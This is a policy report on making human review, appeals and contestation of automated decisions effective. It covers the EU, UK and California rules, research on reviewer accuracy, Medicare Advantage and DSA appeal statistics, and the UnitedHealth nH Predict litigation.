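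People are unreliable about their own reasons too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, then explained their choice by its quality. An official's letter explaining a decision may also be a rationalisation, so it is fair to object to holding machines to a standard that humans don't meet. But an office can rerun a model on thousands of applications with only the name changed. It can't do this with an official, so it has less excuse for relying on the model's explanation.

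Faithfulness also matters less for a justification than for an account of what produced the result. If the file is correct and the rule clearly requires a refusal, the refusal is justified however the model arrived at it. A claimant can check the facts and the rule without knowing anything about the model. She can't tell from her own letter whether the office waived the same rule for others, so the office has to compare cases to find out.

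The risk is much smaller when a formula makes the decision and a language model only writes the letter. The lender's software can save the inputs, the rule and the arithmetic when it applies the formula, and copy the figures into the letter without letting the model change them. The woman would then read that the lender had recorded an income of $35,000 and a debt ratio of 45 percent, and that these gave her 350 points when she needed 400. She would also read that the lender had counted a car loan among her debts, and could reply that she had paid off the loan.

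## Making human review effective

In human review, a person examines a system's output and has the authority and information to change it. If an applicant writes to a lender to say that a car loan has been repaid, the letter is useful only if someone there reads it and can change the result. Lawmakers rely on human review because a person can notice facts that the software has no field for, make an exception, and answer for the decision afterwards. It is also a convenient compromise, since an organisation can keep its software and still tell people that a human decided.

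The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives examples of mistakes a human reviewer might catch. Fraud software may flag a payment that looks huge only because of a misplaced comma. A warehouse system may mark an employee as underperforming for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

To catch the mistake about the dentist, a reviewer has to know that the system counts lateness whatever the cause. She needs to see the employee's calendar or phone him, because the score doesn't show that he had an appointment. She also needs a few minutes to check, the power to cancel the warning, and a manager who won't hold it against her if she does.

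An organisation can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI system without forbidding it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that makes recommendations to caseworkers. According to a public register, the caseworkers have the final say, but a study participant pointed out that the register couldn't show their working conditions. They might be short of time, and might have to write a report, checked by quality-assurance staff, to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation. If caseworkers can agree with one click but must write a page to disagree, they will tend to agree in doubtful cases. An office that wants written reasons for disagreements could also ask for them in a random sample of agreements.

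### How the legal tests differ

The EU's data protection authorities ruled out "token" review in their 2017 guidance. They also expect the reviewer to be competent and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch Data Protection Authority adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot consider anything beyond the algorithm's data.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, calls for a trained reviewer to consider each case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

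The regulator also examined automated recruitment at more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Most employers thought they were using decision support, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that hiring managers often ignored candidates with low scores. In its case study, a manager reads the answers of candidates marked "green" but only glances at those marked "red" before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, so two applicants for the same job can have different legal rights.

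California's privacy regulations set a three-part test for human review. As the law firm Kegler Brown summarises it, the reviewer must understand the output, analyse the relevant information and have authority to change the decision, but the test does not cover how long the reviewer spends. The law firm Littler doubts that such review is practical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, declined to clarify the threshold further.

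From 1 July 2027, a separate California law, SB 947, will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. An earlier version required an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The version the governor signed in September 2026 lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

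Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner records show ninety idle minutes. A reviewer who opens the same records will find the same ninety minutes and can corroborate the system's output. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) fairly describes this as checking "a machine's homework using the machine's own numbers". If the worker spent that time helping an injured colleague, the reviewer would have to talk to someone to find out.

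SB 947 still gives workers some protection. An employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. In an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the system. But only public officials can enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

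The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, which would cover deactivations like those that led to Uber's fine. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff need the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing this. It doesn't specify what evidence they must look at, so a platform could still give a reviewer only a score.

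### The English duty to make inquiries

An older rule in English law fills part of this gap for public bodies. In a House of Lords judgment reported in 1977, Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask himself the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needs to answer it. The case began in 1976, when the education secretary ordered Tameside council, near Manchester, to go ahead with a school reorganisation that its newly elected councillors had dropped. He thought they had too little time to select pupils for the grammar schools they wanted to keep. The House of Lords held that his order was unlawful.

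The law firm Browne Jacobson applies the duty to make reasonable inquiries to councils that use AI. A council that can't explain the source or quality of an important input may struggle to defend its decision. Suppose a housing officer refuses to give a family priority because a system rates their risk of homelessness as low. If she doesn't know whether the system counted the family's eviction notice, she should find out or ask them. If a court thinks she failed to make reasonable inquiries, it can quash the refusal even if the score was correct.

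A council can't avoid the *Tameside* duty by adding an employee at the end of an automated process, because compliance depends on what that employee found out. But courts usually leave the extent of the inquiry to the official, and intervene only if no reasonable official would have considered it sufficient. The duty may be more demanding when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) reports that a recent case suggests this for some immigration detention decisions.

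| Test | Evidence beyond the output | Time or staffing | Protection for a reviewer who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidance on Article 22 | All relevant data | No figure | None stated |
| California privacy regulations | Any other relevant information | None stated | None stated |
| California SB 947 | Optional | None stated | None specific to reviewers |
| EU Platform Work Directive | None stated | Enough staff for effective oversight | Yes |
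| *Tameside* duty (public bodies) | Whatever a reasonable inquiry requires | Depends on the case | None |

### Whether reviewers catch errors

In 2022, Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight helps governments justify using faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

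More recent experiments support his doubts about reviewers. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from simulated AI systems. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, they favoured that race too, up to 90 percent of the time. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

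These results partly reflect how hard the task is. A reviewer who sees one reasonable-looking recommendation at a time can't tell that the system treats other candidates differently, though an auditor comparing thousands of recommendations could.

But reviewers also miss mistakes within a single case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, perhaps because those cases were also harder for people to judge.

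Judges sometimes override risk scores, but their overrides aren't necessarily improvements. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges followed one bail tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently by making good use of information the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* also reports that, in sentencing, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and while a defendant's youth might be a good reason for leniency, race is not.

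Another analysis is more favourable to judges. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues used a randomised trial in Wisconsin and found that a risk tool's recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of judges' bail decisions. Replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions less accurate. So the evidence doesn't show that machines should generally make the final decision, even on bail.

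Reviewers can do better with a tool designed to help them check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor wins because the defendant never responds. The researchers built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its recommendation to the relevant passage in the file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching many documents.

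Worledge and colleagues used citations instead of a general account of the model's reasoning because earlier studies had found that such accounts can increase reliance on wrong answers. A quoted contract lets the reviewer check the claim herself, but it won't show her a payment that is missing from the file, and a defendant who never responds won't report it.

### Testing a review stage

An office can measure its own reviewers by planting errors. Suppose it creates 50 fictitious cases, each with a known mistake, and mixes them into the normal workload. If reviewers catch 15, they catch 30 percent. If the system gets 5 percent of real cases wrong, and reviewers do equally well on those, the error rate falls only to 3.5 percent:

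5% × (1 − 0.30) = 3.5%.

Airports already do something similar, using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests a related exercise of deliberately giving reviewers misleading information. Results from such tests are a much better basis for planning than a guess. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they review. At that rate, the error rate in the example would fall to 1 percent.

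With only 50 planted errors, the result is imprecise. Reviewers who catch 15 might have a true catch rate from about 19 to 44 percent, which would leave an error rate between 2.8 and 4 percent. The office should also look at which errors they missed. Suppose 25 of the errors are visible in the file, such as a wrong date of birth, and the other 25 can be found only by phoning the claimant. If reviewers catch 14 of the visible errors and one of the others, they are reading the files but not phoning claimants, and more training in how to read a score wouldn't change that.

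Errors planted to test reviewers should also be rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. An office that tests its staff mostly on wrong decisions will therefore overestimate how alert they are in everyday work, where errors are rarer.

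The office should plant correct cases as well as incorrect ones, since reviewers can also wrongly overturn correct decisions. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 30 percent of those errors but overturn 1 percent of the correct decisions, the error rate falls only to 4.45 percent.

Some errors may also never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends on reviewers' competence and on which outputs they see. If reviewers see only the cases where the system is unsure, and these contain 60 percent of its errors, then catching 30 percent of the errors they see removes just 18 percent of all errors. The original 5 percent error rate would fall to 4.1 percent.

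Time per case is easier to measure. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each default judgment, checking more than a dozen requirements. The files that Worledge and colleagues collected averaged 55 pages, so that is just over four seconds a page. Their trained annotators took 14.1 minutes per case. Of 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, they found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented it and 10 percent should have led to a smaller award. Very short review times are a good reason for suspicion, though a reviewer can also spend a long time on a case without thinking about it.

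Override rates are the easiest measure to misread, because a low rate may just mean that the system is accurate, as with the bank officer's scores. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that reviewers should override the system often enough to prove that they can, but a target for disagreement would encourage them to change correct decisions.

An override rate doesn't show whether reviewers are correcting errors. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. One team overrides exactly those 200, leaving no errors. Another overrides 200 at random, which corrects about 4 errors and creates about 196, leaving about 392. Both teams have an override rate of 2 percent. To find out whether the overrides were right, the office can have someone independent recheck a sample of overrides and agreements.

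### When to limit human review

Research outside law supports Huq's argument that reviewers can add more errors than they remove. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Human review can also make decisions less consistent, since different reviewers may decide identical files differently. The Dutch Data Protection Authority accepts that avoiding human bias can be a reason to use an algorithm instead.

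These are good arguments against asking a reviewer to repeat a calculation that the software does better. They are weaker when the reviewer has evidence that the software lacks. A reviewer is unlikely to improve on a correctly programmed benefit formula, but she can find out that the payslip in a claimant's file belongs to someone else.

Reviewing fewer decisions can also give reviewers time to examine each one properly. Suppose an office has 1,000 hours to review 10,000 decisions, which allows six minutes for each. Suppose also that 500 of the decisions are wrong, and that reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of the correct decisions they see. These error rates are assumptions that the office would have to test.

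| | Review everything | Review 2,000 selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Errors among reviewed cases | 500 | 300 |
| Share caught | 30% | 70% |
| Errors corrected | 150 | 210 |
| New errors | 95 | 17 |
| Net reduction | 55 | 193 |

The cases selected for human review should include those with missing or contradictory records, those where the person has sent new evidence, and those that depend on a judgment about conduct or hardship. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends individual approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people, with lighter monitoring of other decisions. The office should still check a random sample of the remaining cases, because its selection method may miss whole categories of error.

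Under the British draft guidance, the 8,000 decisions that this approach leaves unreviewed are solely automated, so the people affected must get the safeguards for such decisions. The office would have to admit that software decided those cases, which is better than paying someone for six-minute reviews that only make the decisions look human. A benefits office could, for example, let software approve straightforward claims and send every proposed refusal to a reviewer with time to phone the claimant.

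## Appeals and the correction of errors

Even an office that reviews its refusals carefully will send out some wrong ones. Correcting them usually depends on an appeal, which is the reconsideration of a finished decision. An appeal can begin before anyone in the office notices the mistake, but only if the affected person requests it.

Medicare Advantage in the United States and the Digital Services Act (DSA) in the European Union handle appeals differently. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, its insurance programme for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before some kinds of care. The DSA lets people challenge decisions by online platforms, such as removing a post or suspending a seller's account.

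| Choice | Medicare Advantage | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | The patient, a representative or the treating doctor | People whose post or account the platform restricted, and people whose report it rejected |
| Grounds | The plan should cover the care | The decision misapplied the law or the platform's rules |
| Deadline | 65 days for most denials; noon on the day before coverage ends for a nursing stay | At least six months for a complaint to the platform |
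| Who decides | Usually the insurer, then an independent reviewer | The platform, or an outside dispute body |
| Effect meanwhile | A nursing stay loses coverage on the stated date | The restriction stays in place |
| New evidence | Allowed | Depends on the platform |
| Remedy | The insurer must cover the care | The platform must reverse its own mistakes, but outside decisions don't bind it |
| Others with the same error | No automatic correction | No automatic correction |

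### Designing an appeal

Letting someone else appeal helps people who can't do it themselves. A patient recovering from surgery may be unable to write a letter, but her doctor can, and already has her records. The DSA also lets people appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), 39 percent of the eligible disputes this outside body received in the year to March 2026 were attempts to have such content removed.

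The permitted grounds for an appeal determine which mistakes it can correct. If a reviewer may ask only whether a lender applied its formula properly, a borrower whose employer's payroll system failed will lose again, because she needs an exception to the formula.

Someone about to lose care needs a fast decision more than a long time to appeal. Patients in skilled nursing facilities, which provide rehabilitation after a hospital stay, normally get at least two days' notice that coverage will end. If they appeal in time, an independent reviewer decides within days, but a confused patient whose daughter lives in another city can easily miss a deadline of noon the next day.

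Most other appeals go first to the organisation that made the decision, which has the file and can fix an obvious mistake at once, but may defend itself instead. Medicare Advantage insurers, like the welfare offices in *Goldberg*, must therefore give the appeal to someone new to the case. The DSA bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question from the European Parliament, asks the European Commission how it enforces that ban.

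Suspending a decision during an appeal protects people who would be seriously harmed if it took effect before the appeal ended. Suppose an insurer stops covering a nursing bed that costs $400 a day, and the reviewer takes two days. Continuing coverage during the appeal costs the insurer at most $800. Without that coverage, the patient must risk paying the $800 herself or go home, and winning the appeal may come too late for her rehabilitation. Suspension is harder to justify when appeals take months, since people with hopeless cases would then have a reason to appeal for the delay.

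The reviewer also needs to see the appellant's explanation and evidence. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the Commission's preliminary finding was that the appeal forms on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to allow either. A reviewer who sees only the original post can correct a misreading of it but can't learn missing context, such as that the post was a quotation from a play.

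Users who win a dispute don't always get a remedy. User Rights, another outside body under the DSA, measured how often users got what they had asked for, including in cases that the platform settled early. According to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, the rate was 69 percent for TikTok, 53 percent for LinkedIn and below 7 percent for Meta's platforms.

An appeal normally corrects one person's result, even when the cause is a faulty rule, such as a miscoded ninety-day limit. An office can at least require a reason code for every reversal, so that staff can see when many reversals share the same fault and then search for similar cases.

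### What a reversal rate cannot show

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019. Insurers wholly or partly overturned about 380,000 denials, 80.7 percent of those they reconsidered.

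The success rate of appeals measures errors only among the denials that people appeal. Suppose people appeal 10 out of 100 denials and win 8, a success rate of 80 percent. By the reviewer's standard, 8 of those 10 denials were wrong. Nobody has reconsidered the other 90, so the error rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 8 percent, if those were all right, to 98 percent, if they were all wrong.

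The same arithmetic gives a range of about 9 to 98 percent for Medicare Advantage. The true figure is probably well below 80 percent, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. But illness and confusion keep some people with good cases from appealing, and the appeal figures don't show how many.

Even the lower end depends on what counts as a mistake. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked the necessary documents. If a third of the reversals were of this kind, the share of denials known to be wrong on the original evidence would fall from about 9 percent to about 6. But the patient still had to wait for care that her doctor had ordered, and the insurer might have obtained the missing documents with a phone call.

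A lower bound on errors can still show that a claim about accuracy is false. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, imagine a platform that removes a million posts and aims to be wrong about no more than 3 percent of them. If it reverses 47,000 removals on appeal, it has conceded an error rate of 4.7 percent and missed its target, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. That conclusion would fail only if more than 36 percent of the reversals were mistaken or made for some other reason, such as goodwill.

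Reversals on appeal are a valid check on the original decisions only if the reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same standard as the original decision-maker. Even then, a low count doesn't show that a platform is doing well because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, a company can reduce its reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any wrong decisions.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

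The best-known statistic about insurance algorithms is the rate at which denials are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing her with about six million earlier patients. In November 2023, patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging it used the tool to cut off care their plans covered.

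Many headlines gave the tool a "90 percent error rate". Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces this number to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of denials were reversed on appeal but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If 0.2 percent of 100,000 denials led to an appeal, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would show that at least 180 denials were wrong, but not how many of the 99,800 unappealed denials were.

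Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that others appealed on his behalf and that the later services were not covered, but denies liability. His case is therefore not among the reversals, and if his family is right, the denial was an error that the appeals did not correct.

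The evidence doesn't show how many Medicare Advantage denials involve an algorithm.

| Denials | What is known |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, skilled nursing facilities | naviHealth uses nH Predict, but the parties dispute whether it determines coverage |
| UnitedHealth, inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals | On the evidence before the court, naviHealth does not use nH Predict |
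| Humana | Plaintiffs in a separate suit make nearly identical allegations about nH Predict |
| The 4.1 million denials in 2024 as a whole | KFF's data don't cover the use of algorithms or separate denials by type of care |

*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, had told Becker's that the tool guides care planning and is not used to make coverage determinations. Potter cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. If those documents describe what happened, staff had a strong reason to follow the prediction even if they made every decision themselves.

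The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose and use, staff incentives and its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth can withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how strongly managers pressed staff to follow the tool's predictions without being able to check those predictions.

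The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but its timing doesn't show how much was due to the software rather than to new staff and policies.

No court had approved the suit as a class action by September 2026. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for that approval and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

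### Complaints against online platforms

The DSA has produced far more appeals. Users appealed 165 million decisions internally in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the most recent half-year figures, which cover the second half of 2025. The largest platforms wholly or partly reversed 39.1 percent of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of those platforms' own reports.

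Reversal rates vary widely around the average. YouTube reversed 9.6 percent, TikTok 46.2 percent and the online shop SHEIN 93.5 percent, while Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. YouTube might make better first decisions than SHEIN or be more reluctant to admit mistakes, and the two also handle very different material.

The DSA requires human involvement in all 45.3 million of these complaints, which may be feasible even at this scale. At two minutes each, they would take about 1.5 million hours, or six months of full-time work for roughly 1,700 people. Two minutes is enough to look at a photograph, but probably not to review a suspended account with years of posts.

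Users submitted only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a reported outcome. Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, points out in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that these bodies must be free or charge only a nominal fee, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason so few users turn to them.

The outside bodies decided 85.5 percent of their completed disputes against the platform. At one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, 72 percent of decisions in the year to March 2026 were default decisions, which the centre makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't supply the content. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned 59 percent of the platforms' decisions. If other bodies count defaults in the same way, the 85.5 percent partly measures how often platforms didn't supply the content.

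Suspended users fare worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but got the content it needed for fewer than 150 of them, and it overturned the suspension in 35 percent of those. Its decisions take 65 days on average, so a suspended shop could lose two months of sales while it waits. Even if the shop then wins by default, it could remain suspended because the platform doesn't have to comply.

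### Accuracy against the right to appeal

Suppose two systems each deny 100,000 claims. System A is wrong in 4 percent of its denials and allows no appeal. System B is wrong in 6 percent, but anyone can appeal, and 80 percent of the wrongly denied people who appeal win.

| | Wrong denials | Corrected on appeal | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| B, if half of the wrongly denied appeal | 6,000 | 2,400 | 3,600 |
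| B, if a tenth of them appeal | 6,000 | 480 | 5,520 |

If *N* is the number of wrong denials, *t* the share of wrongly denied people who appeal and *w* the share of those who win, the number of errors left is

*N* × (1 − *t* × *w*).

B leaves fewer errors than A only if more than about 42 percent of wrongly denied people appeal. That threshold would be higher if it accounted for any correct denials that reviewers overturn by mistake, and for the time people go without care or money before they win. An agency choosing between the two systems should therefore ask for evidence of how many wrongly denied people appeal, as well as of accuracy. An overall appeal rate isn't enough, because rightly denied people appeal too.

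The average can also hide who benefits. Suppose half of each system's errors fall on people with a doctor or relative to help them, and half on people with nobody. If 70 percent of wrongly denied people in the first group appeal against B's decisions and 30 percent in the second do, B still leaves 3,600 errors, of which 1,320 affect people with help and 2,280 affect people without it. A would leave 2,000 in each group. Replacing A with B would reduce the total number of errors while making things worse for the people least able to protect themselves.

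### Why people don't appeal

Some people never learn that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey of insured American adults, KFF found that most of those with a denied claim did not know they had a right to appeal. Others know but are too ill, can't get the records in time, or assume that the computer must be right. Someone who depends on a landlord or employer may also worry about the consequences of complaining.

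Small errors can go uncorrected the longest in a system that relies on appeals, because each person has little to gain by appealing. Spending six hours to recover $60 makes little sense for one person, even if the same mistake costs 10,000 people $600,000 in total.

Appeal rates also vary widely between insurers. Patients or doctors appealed 19.9 percent of CVS Health's denials in 2024 but only 1.6 percent of Kaiser's. Their plans differ in what they deny and how closely they work with doctors, so these figures don't show which insurer makes appealing easier. An insurer could find out by calling a random sample of people who didn't appeal and asking why.

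Some obstacles to appealing are easy to remove. An office can accept appeals by phone, put a reply form in the denial letter and let a doctor or charity appeal on a person's behalf. It can also stop asking people to send documents it already has. These measures still won't help someone who never opened the letter.

### Automatic referral and random re-examination

Automatic referral sends a case to another reviewer without waiting for the person to ask. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that reconsiders a denial and upholds any part of it must forward the case to an independent reviewer. A patient too exhausted to appeal again still gets the outside review, whereas a DSA user has to start a new case with a different body.

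88.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials never reach the first reconsideration. Referring every denial would mean 4.1 million reviews a year instead of about 470,000. The reviewers would have only the original file, so they would miss errors that new evidence from the patient could reveal. If they caught 40 percent of B's errors from the file alone, 3,600 would remain, the same number as when half of the people wrongly denied file an appeal. Automatic referral is easiest to justify when the loss is severe and the person is unlikely to appeal, as when an insurer ends nursing care for a patient with dementia.

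Random re-examination is much cheaper and can show how many errors the appeals miss. Return to the example in which the known error rate could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. Suppose independent reviewers re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed, and find 200 wrong. The overall share of wrong denials is then about 26 percent, since

8% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%.

Allowing for chance, the range is roughly 24 to 28 percent. The office should also correct the 200 cases it has found and look for others like them.

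The US Department of Labor has run such a programme, Denied Claims Accuracy, since 2001. It samples denied unemployment claims and checks whether the denials were correct. A programme like this could have exposed a fault such as Michigan's wage-spreading without depending on the accused to log in to accounts they had abandoned.

The new reviewers must be able to see mistakes that the original ones missed. In a 2019 study cited by Agarwal and colleagues, David Ames and colleagues found that quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on how often higher courts sent cases back. The board had randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its draft decisions for this review. Reviewers who share the original decision-makers' training may approve the same mistakes, so some of the sampled decisions should go to outsiders, who should also contact the people affected.

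### Appeals written or decided by AI

Language models can make it much easier to appeal. Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health, for example, offer tools that help patients draft appeals against insurers. If tools like these raised the share of wrongly denied people who appeal in system B from 10% to 50%, the number of uncorrected errors would fall from 5,520 to 3,600, even if the original decisions didn't improve.

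Tools for drafting appeals might mostly benefit people who would have found help anyway, since the tools can't assist a patient who doesn't know she has a case. They may also hurt a patient's appeal if they invent a medical study and the reviewer notices. Charities and clinics could reduce both problems by offering the tools directly to patients and checking the drafts.

Making appeals easier to file will also bring more weak ones, and organisations may respond by restricting access. Under the DSA, platforms can suspend people who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Some limit is reasonable, but someone who filed several bad complaints may still be right about the next one.

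Software that decides appeals could clear a backlog of cases, but it might repeat the original mistake. If one model misreads seasonal workers' pay and the appeals model was trained on the same past decisions, the appeals model may uphold almost all of the resulting denials. The low reversal rate would then look like evidence that the first model was accurate.

As with first decisions, a safer arrangement lets the software grant appeals but never refuse them. It would send every appeal it can't grant to a person who hasn't seen its assessment, and the office would still need to check a sample of the approvals.

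## Proposed ways to make automated decisions contestable

Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can effectively challenge a decision and have it corrected. A right to appeal provides some contestability, but the person may still lose for lack of evidence, or win a ruling that the organisation can ignore. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to address these problems, but organisations have tried few of them on real decisions.

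Contestation differs from both explanation and recourse. Take the woman whom a lender refused because its file showed a debt ratio of 45 percent when the true figure was 20. An explanation shows her that the ratio lowered her score by 90 points. Algorithmic recourse shows her how to get a better result next time, for instance by paying off debts. Contestation lets her prove that the ratio is 20 percent and get the loan now. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the refusal was correct, while contestation allows that it may have been wrong.

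Recourse, or advice on what an applicant could change to get approved, is useful to people whom the lender rightly refused. Good advice makes a borrower more likely to repay as well as raising her score. Paying off a debt can do both, but rewording her job title might only raise her score. The advice should also involve things she can change, and it may be out of date if the lender replaces its model before she reapplies. For someone wrongly refused, however, recourse means doing extra work because of the lender's mistake.

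### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five things whose absence can defeat a challenge.

| What is missing | Example | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | A lender refuses a loan without saying why | A duty to explain |
| Evidence | The lender cites a high debt ratio, but the applicant can't check or test it | Access to evidence |
| A forum | A platform gives details of a post it removed but accepts no appeals | Mandatory appeals |
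| Standards | A board hears appeals but can decide them however it likes | Published standards and precedents |
| A remedy | A credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct its record | A duty to correct |

Stewart argues that existing laws focus on the reasons for a decision and neglect the evidence behind it. This is somewhat overstated, since American borrowers can already get their credit reports and dispute mistakes, and Europeans can ask to see their data. But neither right lets an applicant find out whether correcting a mistake would have changed the decision.

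More specific reasons can give applicants some of the evidence they need to contest a decision. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules from October 2026, Kerry Thornhill points out that an applicant can do little if told only that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer wrote that its records showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, the applicant could check the record or argue about which experience was relevant. Thornhill also wants organisations to record what their human reviewers actually considered.

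### A study of 168 legal cases

To see how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 over algorithmic decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and benefits, and 120 of them had ended. Stewart counted a dispute as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or court order for the plaintiff, or a regulator's formal finding against the organisation.

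| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 | 88% |
| Partial | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 109 | 101 | 93% |
| None | 11 | 1 | 9% |

In the only dispute that succeeded without evidence, a public outcry and pressure from legislators led California to restore unemployment accounts that it had locked in large numbers. Explanations seemed to make little difference. People with evidence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time whether or not they had received a good explanation, while all four disputes with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

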